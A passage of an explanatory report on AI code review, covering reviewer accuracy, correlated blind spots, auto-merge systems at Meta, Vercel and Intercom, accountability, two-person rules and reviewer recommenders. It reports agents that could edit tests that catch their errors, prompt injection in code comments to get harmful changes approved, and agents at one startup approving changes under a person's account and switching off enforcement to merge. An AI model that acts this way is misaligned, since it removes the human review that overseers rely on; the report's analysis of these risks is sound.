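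AI reviewers often comment on the right file without identifying the bug. Across the six leading models, 80% of reviews commented on the file that contained the bug, but only 56% identified it. A comment on the right file might still help an expert find the bug, or the expert might reject the wrong explanation and move on without finding it.

False alarms are harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real change. Zhang and colleagues used 50 changes in which experts had listed 136 issues. The median commercial tool, tested in spring 2026, found 46.7% of the issues (its recall), and 44.5% of its comments matched one (its precision). Every tool missed the same six issues. The true precision is probably higher, since several tools agreed on 41 concerns that the experts hadn't listed. In a separate sample of 150 comments, experts judged that 61% identified real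 problems.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a combined measure of precision and recall was nearly 28 points lower for changes of 1,000 lines or more than for changes of up to 50 lines. So AI reviewers do worst on the changes that take experts the longest. Two of the researchers work for companies whose tools the study evaluates, but it's more independent than most alternatives. Zhang and colleagues point out that every vendor that publishes its own benchmark ranks first in it.

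A tool can also make mostly useful comments but miss most defects. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems found about a third. They ran on GPT-5.2 and a smaller model, both now out of date, so the gap between the two measures matters more than the scores.

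Judging whether a whole change is acceptable is harder than listing possible problems. Shen and colleagues asked three Claude 5.5 models, newer than those in the bug-finding tests, to judge 90 fixes that agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Opus 5.5 at the highest effort setting in the study still accepted 45% of the wrong fixes, and no other combination of model and effort did better. For 32 of the 55, the bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them was arguably reasonable.

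False alarms were much less common. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected correct fixes in 27 of 315 reviews (9%). If one in six incoming fixes is wrong, roughly the rate Shen and colleagues found among public Django submissions, these error rates would leave about one in eleven accepted fixes wrong. The AI reviewer is therefore useful for filtering an expert's queue but is a poor replacement for the expert. The study's first author also develops a tool that uses this kind of check, so the result goes against his interest.

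*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports even lower accuracy. When asked whether a finished piece of code was correct, models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Agents typically submit code once it passes their own tests, so the remaining mistakes are the ones those tests didn't catch. Many of the changes that Yang and colleagues used date from before coding agents, so their 71.9% may overstate how well AI reviewers do on agents' code.

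### When the author and reviewer have the same blind spots

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, benefits if buyers worry about this, but public data also suggest that it happens. In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents rarely reviewed agent-written code, but in 872 of the 928 conversations where one did, it was reviewing its own work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents were the only reviewers of 22.6% of 33,596 agent-written changes, while 61.4% had no recorded review.

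The danger is that a second check adds little if it fails on the same changes as the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, the second misses 20% of what the first missed, so only 4% get past both. If they miss exactly the same changes, the second reviewer adds nothing and 20% get through. More generally, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

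where $m$ is the miss rate of each reviewer and $r$ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the two reviewers together miss 12%, three times as many as the independent pair.

How well a model reviews its own code seems to depend heavily on the model. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had ten models update old code and then asked each one whether its version still behaved the same way. The models approved 83 of 262 errors (32%). Five of them approved almost none of their own errors, while the other five approved between 20% and all of them. These results are more mixed than *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) would suggest. It argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family will make highly correlated errors because they share training data and design. A company can test how well a model reviews its own code before relying on it.

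Adding a reviewer from another model family might help catch more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so that model may just have been a better reviewer. The experiment was small, and its models are several generations old.

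Yang and colleagues found no benefit from mixing models. One review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57% of the known bugs. Three combined reviews by the same model found 61%, and three by different models found 60%, at more than three times the cost of a single review. Three independent reviews that each missed 43% of the bugs would together have missed only about 8%. Some of the shortfall may be due to the separate agent that merged the three lists, which could have dropped correct findings, but it probably also reflects bugs that all the models find hard.

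One weakness the models share is that they tend to accept the author's account of the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, all the models endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both stated what it should do. An agent that misunderstands its task can write an equally confident description, and a reviewer model from another company may accept it too.

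People and AI reviewers seem to overlap less in the bugs they miss. Claude Opus 5 missed 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 36% of those they hadn't, a correlation of about 0.17 between their misses. If the misses were unrelated, the two percentages would be the same. This is a rough estimate, since the researchers collected the two groups of bugs in different ways. They also found that people did relatively better on maintainability, and AI on severe bugs and reliability problems. An expert who reads a change after an AI reviewer is therefore likely to add something, but the AI review won't have saved the expert that reading time.

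A test can also add information that neither the code's writer nor the AI reviewer has. Cuadron and Gupta used hidden tests to check agents' work and gave the agents one chance to repair each failure. When told only that verification had failed, agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. When told which test had failed, they fixed between a quarter and a half. Teams that want to fix faults before expert review may therefore gain more from better tests than from a review by another model.

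## Merging low-risk changes without a human reviewer

An AI review saves an expert all of her reading time only if the change can merge without her. Some organisations now allow this for changes they consider low-risk. The most detailed public account is by Adams and colleagues, who describe a system at Meta called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). When they published their account in May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, with a peak of about 25,000 reviews a day.

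### How RADAR chooses changes

RADAR first sorts changes by what wrote them, because the later checks depend on the source. The simplest automated source is a *codemod*, a program that makes the same kind of edit throughout a codebase, such as replacing every call to an old function with a call to its successor. If the codemod follows fixed rules, engineers vet it once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the AI review. WordPress VIP's *Auto approvals* (2021) describes a similar rule that doesn't use AI, in which a bot approves any change that contains only harmless edits, such as altered white space.

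Other codemods use a language model to write each edit. Two edits from the same codemod can then differ, so every change needs its own checks. Changes from RACER, Meta's coding agent, also need individual checks. RACER works from *runbooks*, which are prepared prompts for one type of job, such as deleting unused code or repairing broken tests. A runbook's changes can merge without a human reviewer only if, over the previous 60 days, the runbook caused no incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by reviewers, and had a minimum number of changes merged. A daily cap, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes, keeps any one runbook from filling the merge queue. Meta has also permanently blocked some runbooks because they caused incidents or work on sensitive code.

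A clean record proves more if the minimum number of changes is high, but Adams and colleagues don't give that minimum. In Meta's 2023 data, about one change in 600 caused an incident. A runbook with that incident rate would have an 85% chance of getting through 100 changes without an incident, but less than a 4% chance of getting through 2,000. For a runbook with few changes, Meta can probably learn more from the reverts and rejections than from the absence of incidents.

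Changes written by people take a different route, which requires the author to be linked to a team that is on call when things break. The author must also have either a suitable engineering or data job or more than ten changes in the past year. Interns qualify after 60 days. RADAR excludes drafts, changes that a reviewer has already rejected, and changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain files. If a change passes every check, the author can merge it at once and a person reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, which the paper doesn't list, to decide whether to drop the later review as well. The author can always choose to wait for a human reviewer before merging.

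Some code is off limits to all of these sources, including open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, and code covered by US financial-reporting law. The table shows how the remaining checks differ.

| Source | What Meta vets in advance | Default risk cut-off | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based codemod | The codemod | None | No |
| AI codemod | The codemod's configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
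| Agent runbook | The runbook's 60-day record | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks | Yes |
| Person | The author's role and experience | Safest 5% | Yes |

The cut-offs are percentiles of Meta's risk score. People face a stricter cut-off than agents because a trusted runbook does one narrow job repeatedly, while a person's change could be anything. The 20% and 50% figures apply to one large group at Meta and its partners, and other groups set their own. The large group has also loosened its cut-off for automated changes so much that the score excludes few of them, which leaves most of the decision to the AI reviewer.

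The AI reviewer sorts each part of a change into predefined categories. The safe ones include formatting, documentation, extra logging, new tests and the removal of unused code. Warning signs include a likely bug, a security hole or a major restructuring. RADAR accepts a change only if the AI reviewer's confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part falls into a safe category. A single warning sign sends the change to a person. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes with a confidence of 8 turn out to be harmful, so nobody outside Meta can tell how risky those changes are.

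Changes must also pass automated validation, such as the usual builds and tests. Approved automated changes then wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them. This delay adds protection only if someone looks at the waiting changes. The paper gives neither the length of the delay nor the number of objections.

An organisation also has to protect the checks themselves. An agent that edits the tests along with the code could remove the test that would have caught its mistake. RADAR guards against part of this problem by excluding runbooks with "test" in their names. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that 43.1% to 56.2% of agent-written changes to both an application and the files that control its deployment merged without human inspection. According to Stark, a senior manager at the software vendor Ona must approve any change to the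 approval criteria or the AI reviewer's instructions, and any switch to a different AI model.

### What Meta's safety figures mean

Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one third of the rate for other changes. RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate.

RADAR selects low-risk changes, so we would expect lower incident and revert rates even if its AI review were useless. Meta's 2023 test gives a rough idea of how much lower. The half of changes that the best model rated riskier caused 88.5% of the incidents, about eight times as many as the other half. The risk score alone can therefore explain a large part of RADAR's advantage, and the other filters, which favour edits such as formatting and removing unused code, could plausibly explain the rest. The advantage is much smaller for reverts, perhaps because Meta trained the score to predict incidents and not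 everyday mistakes.

Both rates are shares of all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% that it didn't merge. If every revert and incident came from a merged change, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would then be about half that of other changes, and the incident rate about one thirtieth.

Incidents from changes merged without human review should be compared with those the same changes would have caused if a human had reviewed them. Adams and colleagues come closest to this comparison in a footnote, where they report that domain experts examined all the incidents and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is ambiguous, but it probably means that the experts thought a reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. The paper doesn't give the number of experts or incidents, or explain how the experts decided.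 A stronger test would be to mix the faulty changes with harmless ones and check whether reviewers who don't know which changes caused incidents can identify the faulty ones.

Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, as the paper acknowledges. Meta could send a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results, though incidents may be too rare for a small trial. If about 3 in 100,000 eligible changes cause an incident, Meta would need roughly 700,000 changes in each group to reliably detect a doubling of that rate. Reverts are more common, so a trial that counted them could be much smaller.

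Reviewing these changes would probably have been a poor use of people's time, even if they could have caught some of the failures. Suppose other changes still caused incidents at the 2023 rate of 0.17%. One fiftieth of that rate would mean about 18 incidents among the changes RADAR reviewed. If people had spent ten minutes on each of the 331,720 merged changes and prevented half of those incidents, they would have spent about 6,000 hours per incident prevented, compared with 83 hours in the earlier example of experts reading the changes with the highest risk scores. This seems a better argument for RADAR than the footnote, because it holds even if the experts were wrong. It doesn't account for ordinary bugs, undiscovered security holes, or anything the reviewers would have learned.

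Meta also relaxed a cut-off from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say this let more changes through without making them less safe, but their figures can't show either effect. The paper says RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes, but doesn't give the approval rate before Meta relaxed the cut-off. It reports one revert rate and one incident rate for all 535,290 changes, so these could hide an increase in reverts or incidents after the cut-off was relaxed.

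The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%" compared with human-reviewed changes, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The reduction was about 77% if human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or about 70% if they took 3.3 times as long. The paper also reports a 35% reduction in the median time changes spend waiting for and undergoing review. Easy changes would close faster under any system, and Adams and colleagues don't publish the statistical model they used to adjust for such differences.

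### Comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, published by the web hosting company Vercel, offers a more direct comparison. It describes a language model that labels each change high-risk or low-risk from its code, title and description. A person must always review changes to 100 or more files and changes to code with designated owners. Vercel first ran the model silently, then showed engineers its labels, and only then let low-risk changes merge without review. It decided beforehand to end the experiment if the revert rate tripled from its usual 1.7%, emergency rollbacks tripled, or engineers turned against the experiment.

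Authors could still ask for a review of a low-risk change. They skipped review for 671 changes, and engineers reverted none of them. Engineers reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that were reviewed. Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference.

The model had labelled both groups low-risk, so this comparison avoids much of the selection problem in Meta's figures, but not all of it, because developers may have sought reviews for the changes they were least sure about. The difference between no reverts and two could also easily be chance. With no reverts in 671 changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, above the reviewed group's 0.4%.

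Vercel's model labels a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. Meta's RADAR is stricter on this point, requiring every part of a change to fit a category known to be safe. Vercel tuned its model to err towards the high-risk label, but it still gave the low-risk label to 8% of security changes and 7% of changes affecting data integrity. Unless one of the fixed rules applied, those changes could have merged without anyone reading them.

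Automatic merging may also have freed reviewers for riskier work. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over five. The wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%, although the model's warning comments may have prompted them to look. The share of high-risk changes that Vercel classes as rubber-stamped fell only slightly, from 12.4% to 11.9%. One rollback during the experiment involved an incident, and it came from a change that the model had labelled high-risk and a person had approved.

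Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI approves over 19% of the customer-service company's changes without a human reviewer. The AI reviewer refuses large changes, which encourages engineers to split them up. In a pilot, none of just over 100 automatically approved changes was reverted, though a true revert rate of 2% would also produce no reverts in 100 changes about 13% of the time. The article also gives revert rates for the company's backend of 0.53% for AI-written code and 5.39% for human-written code. These rates are less relevant than the pilot and help little in judging whether automatic approval is safe, because they compare who wrote the code, not how it was reviewed.

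If a model can approve changes, an attacker could also hide instructions to it in a code comment, a trick known as *prompt injection*. Vercel strips out invisible characters that could carry such instructions, and it never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. It describes the worst case as one low-risk change getting approved. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker would use prompt injection to get a harmful change labelled low-risk.

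Organisations no longer need to build their own system for approving changes automatically. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators have been able since September to count Copilot's approval towards the number of approvals a change needs. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A company can therefore turn on automatic approval quickly, even if it lacks the records of incidents and reverts that Meta uses to decide which sources to trust.

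### The case for ending mandatory human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that organisations should stop requiring human review for most changes, including new features and routine clean-ups. He thinks agents can already serve every purpose of review at lower cost. He also argues that requiring people to review AI-written code is unworkable, because they can't keep up and start approving whatever looks plausible. As AI reviewers improve, they leave fewer defects for people to find, but an hour of human review costs the same.

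Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. His proposal is therefore closer to RADAR than its title suggests. The main difference is that RADAR lets a change through only if it is shown to be safe, while Monperrus would let ordinary changes through unless an AI reviewer is uncertain or the change crosses a risk threshold.

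The argument about overload is his strongest, and it is consistent with the growth in silent approvals and unreviewed changes at the company He and colleagues studied. But it makes at least as strong a case for reviewing fewer changes but doing it properly as for ending mandatory review. Vercel's reviewers reached large, risky changes sooner once the easy ones had left the queue.

The claim that agents can already do the reviewing is weaker. Monperrus calls agent reviews "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable", but the best reviewer in the tests by Yang and colleagues took about ten minutes per change and still missed many known bugs. He recognises that a reviewing model may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code. One of his remedies for missed defects is to have several models review each change, but this barely helped when Yang and colleagues tried it. A human reviewer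 can still help, because people and AI reviewers tend to miss different bugs.

In a longer version of the paper, Monperrus lists a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers as future research. He writes that without one, claims that either is better rest on indirect evidence, and this applies to his own first claim as well.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) notes that if one model writes a change and another approves it, it is unclear what independent evidence remains. The paper suggests heavier checks for high-risk changes, including tests written by people, a review by the code's owner and a gradual release, and much lighter checks for documentation. It doesn't propose that people read every line, which would limit agents to the speed of human reviewers.

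Monperrus also argues that a person needn't review each change to judge whether it fits the system's design. He says design documents and separate architecture reviews do this better, and that reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on surface matters. His evidence about reviewers' comments comes from studies published in 2013 and 2015, and may be out of date, since developers told Newman and colleagues that review has shifted towards design and intent. An architecture review also can't catch an agent that later departs from the agreed design unless a person or tool compares the code with that design.

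### Whether anyone still understands the code

Monperrus suggests that when a change merges, agents could write explanations and summaries to replace the knowledge people gain from reviewing. He accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and recommends pair programming and mentoring to make up for the loss. But the agents' explanations would spread knowledge only if people read and absorbed them.

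Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomly gave each of 54 computer science students either an agent that edited the student's code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses, then answered questions about their own code without being able to see most of it. Those with the agent built the game faster and more accurately but understood the code much less well, even though the agent explained its edits and showed them each one to accept or reject.

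All the students then added features to their games with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because their games worked better to begin with. Once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that, the agent group did worse.

The experiment tested how people write code and did not test removing reviewers. Its participants were students working on a small game for an hour, who differ from engineers maintaining a system for years. It is still relevant to automatic merging, because a person who writes a change by hand at least understands it even if nobody reviews it, whereas there may be nobody who understands a change that an agent writes and software approves.

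Removing unused code without human review hardly reduces shared knowledge, because there is little to know about deleted code. The loss would matter much more for new features. Adams and colleagues say a network analysis shows that the balance between efficiency and shared knowledge is favourable at Meta for now. They add that this may change as RADAR covers more. Their paper doesn't include the analysis.

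### Who answers for an automatic approval

If an automatically merged change causes harm, it may be unclear who should have stopped it. Monperrus replies that companies already let tests and security scanners block or allow releases without naming a person responsible for each verdict, and that they can govern AI reviewers in the same way.

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding tools with the contracts and policies of seven providers. The terms for Cursor, a coding tool, make the user responsible for evaluating the AI's suggestions. Yet Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes a product that can itself approve low-risk changes that meet the customer's criteria. A customer can delegate the checking and remain responsible, so Farrag and Saber don't call this a contradiction. They are concerned that the recorded approval doesn't show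 whether a person or the software made the judgement, so nobody can later establish whether the customer checked anything.

A company can fix part of this by labelling automatic approvals and naming someone responsible for the policy behind them. Intercom labels and logs every AI approval, and it holds the engineer who ships a change accountable for the outcome. This gives an investigator someone to ask, but the engineer may be blamed for an agent's mistake that she had little chance of noticing. Farrag and Saber call this a *moral crumple zone*, a term from earlier research for a situation in which the nearest person absorbs the blame for a failure they could barely control.

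### Rules that require a second person

Some organisations need a second person to approve changes, whatever the risk score, because a law, an audit or a customer contract calls for it. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act (SOX), a US law of 2002, requires listed companies to maintain controls over their financial reporting. Companies commonly comply by preventing anyone from both writing and releasing the same change to the systems behind their accounts. SOX puts some of Meta's code off limits to RADAR.

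SOC 2, a widely used audit of how companies protect customers' data, is more permissive. Its rule on changes requires a company to authorise, test and approve them in a controlled way but, as Manji (2026) points out in *Who Approved This?*, doesn't prescribe review by two people. Vercel makes the same argument for its own system, and Intercom consulted its auditors before expanding automatic approval. A company that has told its auditors that a second person approves every change must still follow that policy or amend it. *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes*, from the software company Camunda, is an example of an amended policy, which requires a second person by default but exempts low-risk changes, such as documentation and corrected typos, that have had an AI review.

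SLSA, a framework for protecting software against tampering, is stricter. Under its current draft, two trusted people must agree to any change to a protected part of a codebase, according to Manji. This rule guards against dishonest insiders and stolen accounts as well as mistakes. Risk scores are a poor substitute because they are based on past accidents, and an engineer who wanted to steal data could disguise the change as a routine clean-up. An AI reviewer can't stand in for the second person either if the engineer who wrote the change also controls the reviewer's instructions. GitHub deals with a similar loophole in its coding agent. Farrag and Saber report that if someone assigns the agent a task, that person's approval doesn't count towards the number of approvals the resulting change needs.

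A company can also formally satisfy a two-person rule when only one person, or nobody, makes the decision. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London financial technology startup whose rules require an approval from someone other than a change's author. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the company merged 263 changes into its main codebase, not counting those by an automated updating tool, and all 263 had such an approval. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

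The same account could also change the rules. In late September and early October, agents using it repeatedly switched off enforcement, merged a change and switched enforcement back on, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from a list of named people, and letting only people change the settings. Three days after the study ended, Bashi's agents were still using Manji's account.

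## Matching changes to the right experts

When a change can't merge automatically, an organisation has to decide whether any competent reviewer will do or whether the change needs a specialist. It then has to find a suitable person with time to read it.

### When a change needs a specialist

An ordinary reviewer would catch some problems anyway, so a specialist's review is worth only the improvement. Let $d_s$ be the chance that a specialist catches a harmful problem and $d_o$ the chance that an ordinary reviewer does. With $p$, $L$ and $c$ as in the ranking rule, each minute of the specialist's time is worth

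$$\frac{p \times L \times (d_s - d_o)}{c}$$

Suppose a change to a login page has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss. An ordinary reviewer would catch the flaw 10% of the time and a specialist 60%. A 20-minute review by the specialist would then prevent $500 more in expected loss than a review by the ordinary reviewer, or $25 per minute of the specialist's time. If the change only reworded an error message, the specialist would do no better than the ordinary reviewer.

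Organisations use *triggers* instead of estimating these numbers for every change. A trigger is a kind of change where either the loss or the gap between reviewers is usually large. The gap is large for authentication, the code that checks who a user is, because a flaw there may let strangers in while everything works normally for real customers. Mistakes in payment code can lose money directly, and the code follows tax and refund rules that most engineers have never had to learn. A data migration, which converts stored records to a new format, can damage them in ways that a revert won't repair. Changes to a public interface, the set of commands that other companies' programs rely on, can break software that the organisation can't fix. Any other irreversible action, such as emailing every customer, should also be a trigger, wherever the code is.

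The easiest way to apply triggers is by location. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS lists the people responsible for different parts of the codebase, so one line can send every change to the payments folder to the payments team. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for a tool in public beta, describes rules that also set how many people must approve. Billing code might need two people, and sample data for tests might need one, once an AI review has passed. If several rules match a change, the strictest applies.

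These rules are easy to get wrong. In Anthropic's tool, the author can count as one of the required people, so a rule requiring one person may result in nobody else reviewing the change. A rule requiring two people doesn't guarantee that either knows the code. GitHub can also count a bot's approval towards the required number. Anthropic therefore advises teams to require approval from the code's owners, give every path an owner, and make sure the owners are people. It also recommends keeping the owners' credentials away from agents, which would have prevented some of the trouble at Manji's startup.

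### A security problem in a harmless-looking file

Suppose an online shop's rules send every change in the login and payments folders to a security specialist. An engineer asks an agent to make failed logins easier to investigate. The agent adds one line to a general logging file outside those folders, so that the shop records the full contents of every failed request. The logs now include the password the customer typed, which is often the correct one entered with a misspelt email address. Everyone in customer support can read these logs.

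No path rule covers the logging file, the tests pass, and the reviewer sees one tidy line that will help with debugging. Meta's RADAR lists extra logging among its safe categories, though it would send the change to a person if its AI reviewer detected the security flaw.

The shop could add the logging file to its rules, but specialists would have to read every harmless new log message, and the next leak might come through a settings file. Path rules can miss such leaks because they select changes by the location of the edited lines, without tracing where the data goes.

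A model that reads the change itself can catch some of these cases. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines both methods (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). A classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve each change, but changes to some paths always need a person's approval. A separate automated security review also blocks the merge until someone has dealt with its findings. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. These are Anthropic's own figures about a product it sells. They reflect all the checks together, so they don't show how well the classifier picks the changes that need people.

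Vercel's classifier missed 8% of security changes, labelling them low-risk. If path rules sent three quarters of a company's security changes to specialists and a classifier missed 8% of the rest, only 2% of the company's security changes would reach no specialist. The true figure would probably be higher, because the changes outside the folders that path rules cover are the ones that look least like security changes.

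### How well ordinary reviewers spot security flaws

The last safeguard is an ordinary reviewer who notices something odd and asks a specialist, but it isn't a strong one. In online experiments, Larissa Braz and colleagues found that many developers miss even well-known kinds of vulnerability when they review code. Asking reviewers to look for security problems made them much more likely to find one.

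So specialists may catch more security flaws partly because they are looking for them, not only because they know more. When specialists are busy, a company could send a moderately sensitive change to an ordinary reviewer with a note asking for a security check. That should work best for flaws that most developers would recognise once they looked. It wouldn't help much when the reviewer lacks the knowledge needed to spot the flaw, such as which staff can read the logs.

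Many of the security flaws in agents' code seem to be familiar ones. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) found 675 security-related changes among more than 33,000 by agents, or about 2%, and the same few weaknesses recurred in them. Some changes used inefficient text-matching patterns, which an attacker can exploit by sending input that takes the program a very long time to process. Others had injection flaws, where the program treats a user's input as a command, or path traversal, where a crafted file name gives access to files outside the intended folder. Automated scanners look for all of these, so specialists shouldn't have to spend much time searching for them by hand.

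Scanners help less with the rest of the work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), another study of agents' changes, notes that security changes often involve subtle design decisions and trade-offs between risks. For example, a specialist might ask whether the shop should keep failed requests at all, which a scanner can't determine by matching patterns in the code.

Specialists are needed for more than the changes that are recognisably about security. A 2% share would mean about 20 security changes a week at a company with 1,000 changes, which sounds manageable, but that count might leave out the logging change and would leave out most payment changes and data migrations.

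Rabbi and Turzo also found that the quality of an agent's commit messages, the notes that describe each saved edit, had little effect on whether reviewers accepted its security changes or how long the reviews took. Earlier studies had found that it mattered for changes written by people. A careful message used to be some evidence of a careful author, but an agent can write one for any change, so it's a poor reason to skip the specialist.

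### Scoring possible reviewers

Once a company knows what kind of expert it needs, software called a *reviewer recommender* can suggest names. Most recommenders start with who has edited or reviewed the same files before. The cHRev method, one of those Hajari and colleagues tested, adds three numbers for each file: the candidate's share of all past review comments, their share of the days on which people worked on those comments, and a recency score. The recency score is 1 for whoever commented last, 1/2 for someone whose last comment came a day earlier, 1/3 for two days earlier, and so on.

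Suppose Ana wrote six of the ten comments on a file and commented on three of the five days when anyone did, but last commented a day before Ben did. She scores 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.7. Ben wrote the other four comments on the other two days and scores 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.8, so the system suggests him. The method adds up each person's scores over all the files in the change.

Choosing reviewers only by their familiarity with the code keeps sending work to the people who already do most of it. WhoDo, a method from Microsoft, therefore divides a familiarity score by $e^{\theta n}$, where $n$ is the number of reviews the candidate has open and $\theta$ sets how much workload matters. Hajari and colleagues used $\theta = 0.5$. At that setting, each open review cuts the score by about 40%. Someone with five open reviews needs a familiarity score 12 times as high as someone with none to rank equally.

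Staff turnover can also leave a file without an expert reviewer if only one person knew it. Hajari and colleagues' own method, SofiaWL, checks whether a change includes any files that too few people know. If so, it suggests a reviewer who knows some but not all of the change and has contributed steadily over the past year. Otherwise it uses WhoDo. In the five projects they studied, between 17% and 30% of reviewed changes included files that too few people knew, so most changes still went to an available expert.

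They tested the methods by replaying more than 80,000 past reviews. For each change, the simulation replaced one of the actual reviewers with the method's top suggestion. It tracked expertise (the share of files in a change that its reviewers had edited or reviewed before), how unevenly the work was spread, and the number of files known to at most one active developer. The table shows the average difference from the actual results for each measure.

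| What the method favours | Expertise | Unevenness of workload | Files at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most past reviews of the files | +15% | +7% | +60% |
| Recent, frequent comments (cHRev) | +11% | −2% | +2% |
| People with the most to learn | −41% | −20% | +72% |
| Familiarity and low workload (WhoDo) | +7% | −11% | +46% |
| Familiarity, low workload and turnover (SofiaWL) | +3% | −12% | −28% |

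In the third row, sending reviews to people who didn't know the code surprisingly failed to spread knowledge, because many of them soon left the project and took what they had learned with them. WhoDo had a milder version of this problem because the people with few open reviews were often the least committed to the project.

In the Rust project, the busiest 20% of reviewers did 84% of the reviews. In simulation, WhoDo reduced this share to 59% and SofiaWL reduced it to 68%, and expertise rose slightly with both. WhoDo spread the work more evenly, but it increased the number of Rust files at risk by 49%, while SofiaWL reduced it by 20%. A company that expects to lose experienced staff would probably prefer SofiaWL.

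Like Hajari and colleagues' earlier count, these results define knowing a file generously, so that anyone who has approved a change to it qualifies. The simulation also assumes that the suggested person does the review, but in practice authors can pick someone else.

### Meta's three trials

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised trials that tested reviewer recommendations on real code authors at Meta. The paper says its findings cast doubt on the conclusions of the simulations, which Peter Rigby also worked on.

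The first trial covered 82,000 changes. Meta's old recommender relied partly on who had last edited the lines, so it kept suggesting people who had moved to other projects. With the new one, someone from the top three suggestions took part in the review 73% of the time, up from 59%. Nine in ten recommendations now appeared within 0.3 seconds, down from 4.4 seconds. Authors clicked on suggestions 27% more often, partly because the names now appeared before they had chosen someone themselves. Reviews didn't get measurably quicker, and reviewers spent about as long looking at each change as before.

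Accuracy here means predicting who will do the review, who may not be the best person to do it. The most important input, at 34%, was how long the candidate had recently spent looking at the same author's changes. The number of reviews the candidate had been assigned came next, at 31%, and having edited the files accounted for only 5%. The recommender seems to have learned mostly who works with whom. Those relationships could become a weak guide to choosing reviewers when an agent writes the change, because the engineer who submits it may be working outside their usual code and away from their usual colleagues.

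For the second trial, with 28,000 authors, Meta made the recommender take workload into account. It measured workload by the time each candidate had spent reviewing in the past week and used this only to reorder the top five suggestions. A test on past data had predicted that the top suggestion would have a 73% lower workload, but in the live trial the reduction was 18%. Authors picked the top name on 20% of changes, down from 30%, because they skipped people who had time but didn't know the code. They clicked on about as many suggestions overall, but further down the list.

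This is the main reason to doubt simulated gains like those for Rust. Authors want someone who can judge the change, and they will ignore a system that offers them someone who is merely available. Meta kept the new version because it shifted some work, but reviews didn't finish any sooner. Microsoft had reported reviews 14% to 21% faster with WhoDo. Ericsson tried a similar idea and decided not to use it.

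The third trial had the simplest design and the clearest benefit. When authors at Meta ask a whole team for a review, everyone on the team may assume that somebody else will do it, which psychologists call the *bystander effect*. For half of the 12,500 authors in the trial, the system also named one person for each team request, picked at random from the top three suggestions. Time in review, which includes waiting, fell by 11.6%, and reviewers didn't spend noticeably less time on each change. One developer worried that the named reviewers would neglect their other work, but changes that already had a named reviewer took no longer than before.

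Ownership rules often name teams, so a company could apply this result by having its rules pick a person as well. None of the three trials measured whether the reviewers found more defects, so the evidence supports naming someone only as a way to speed up reviews.

### Why the best expert shouldn't get everything

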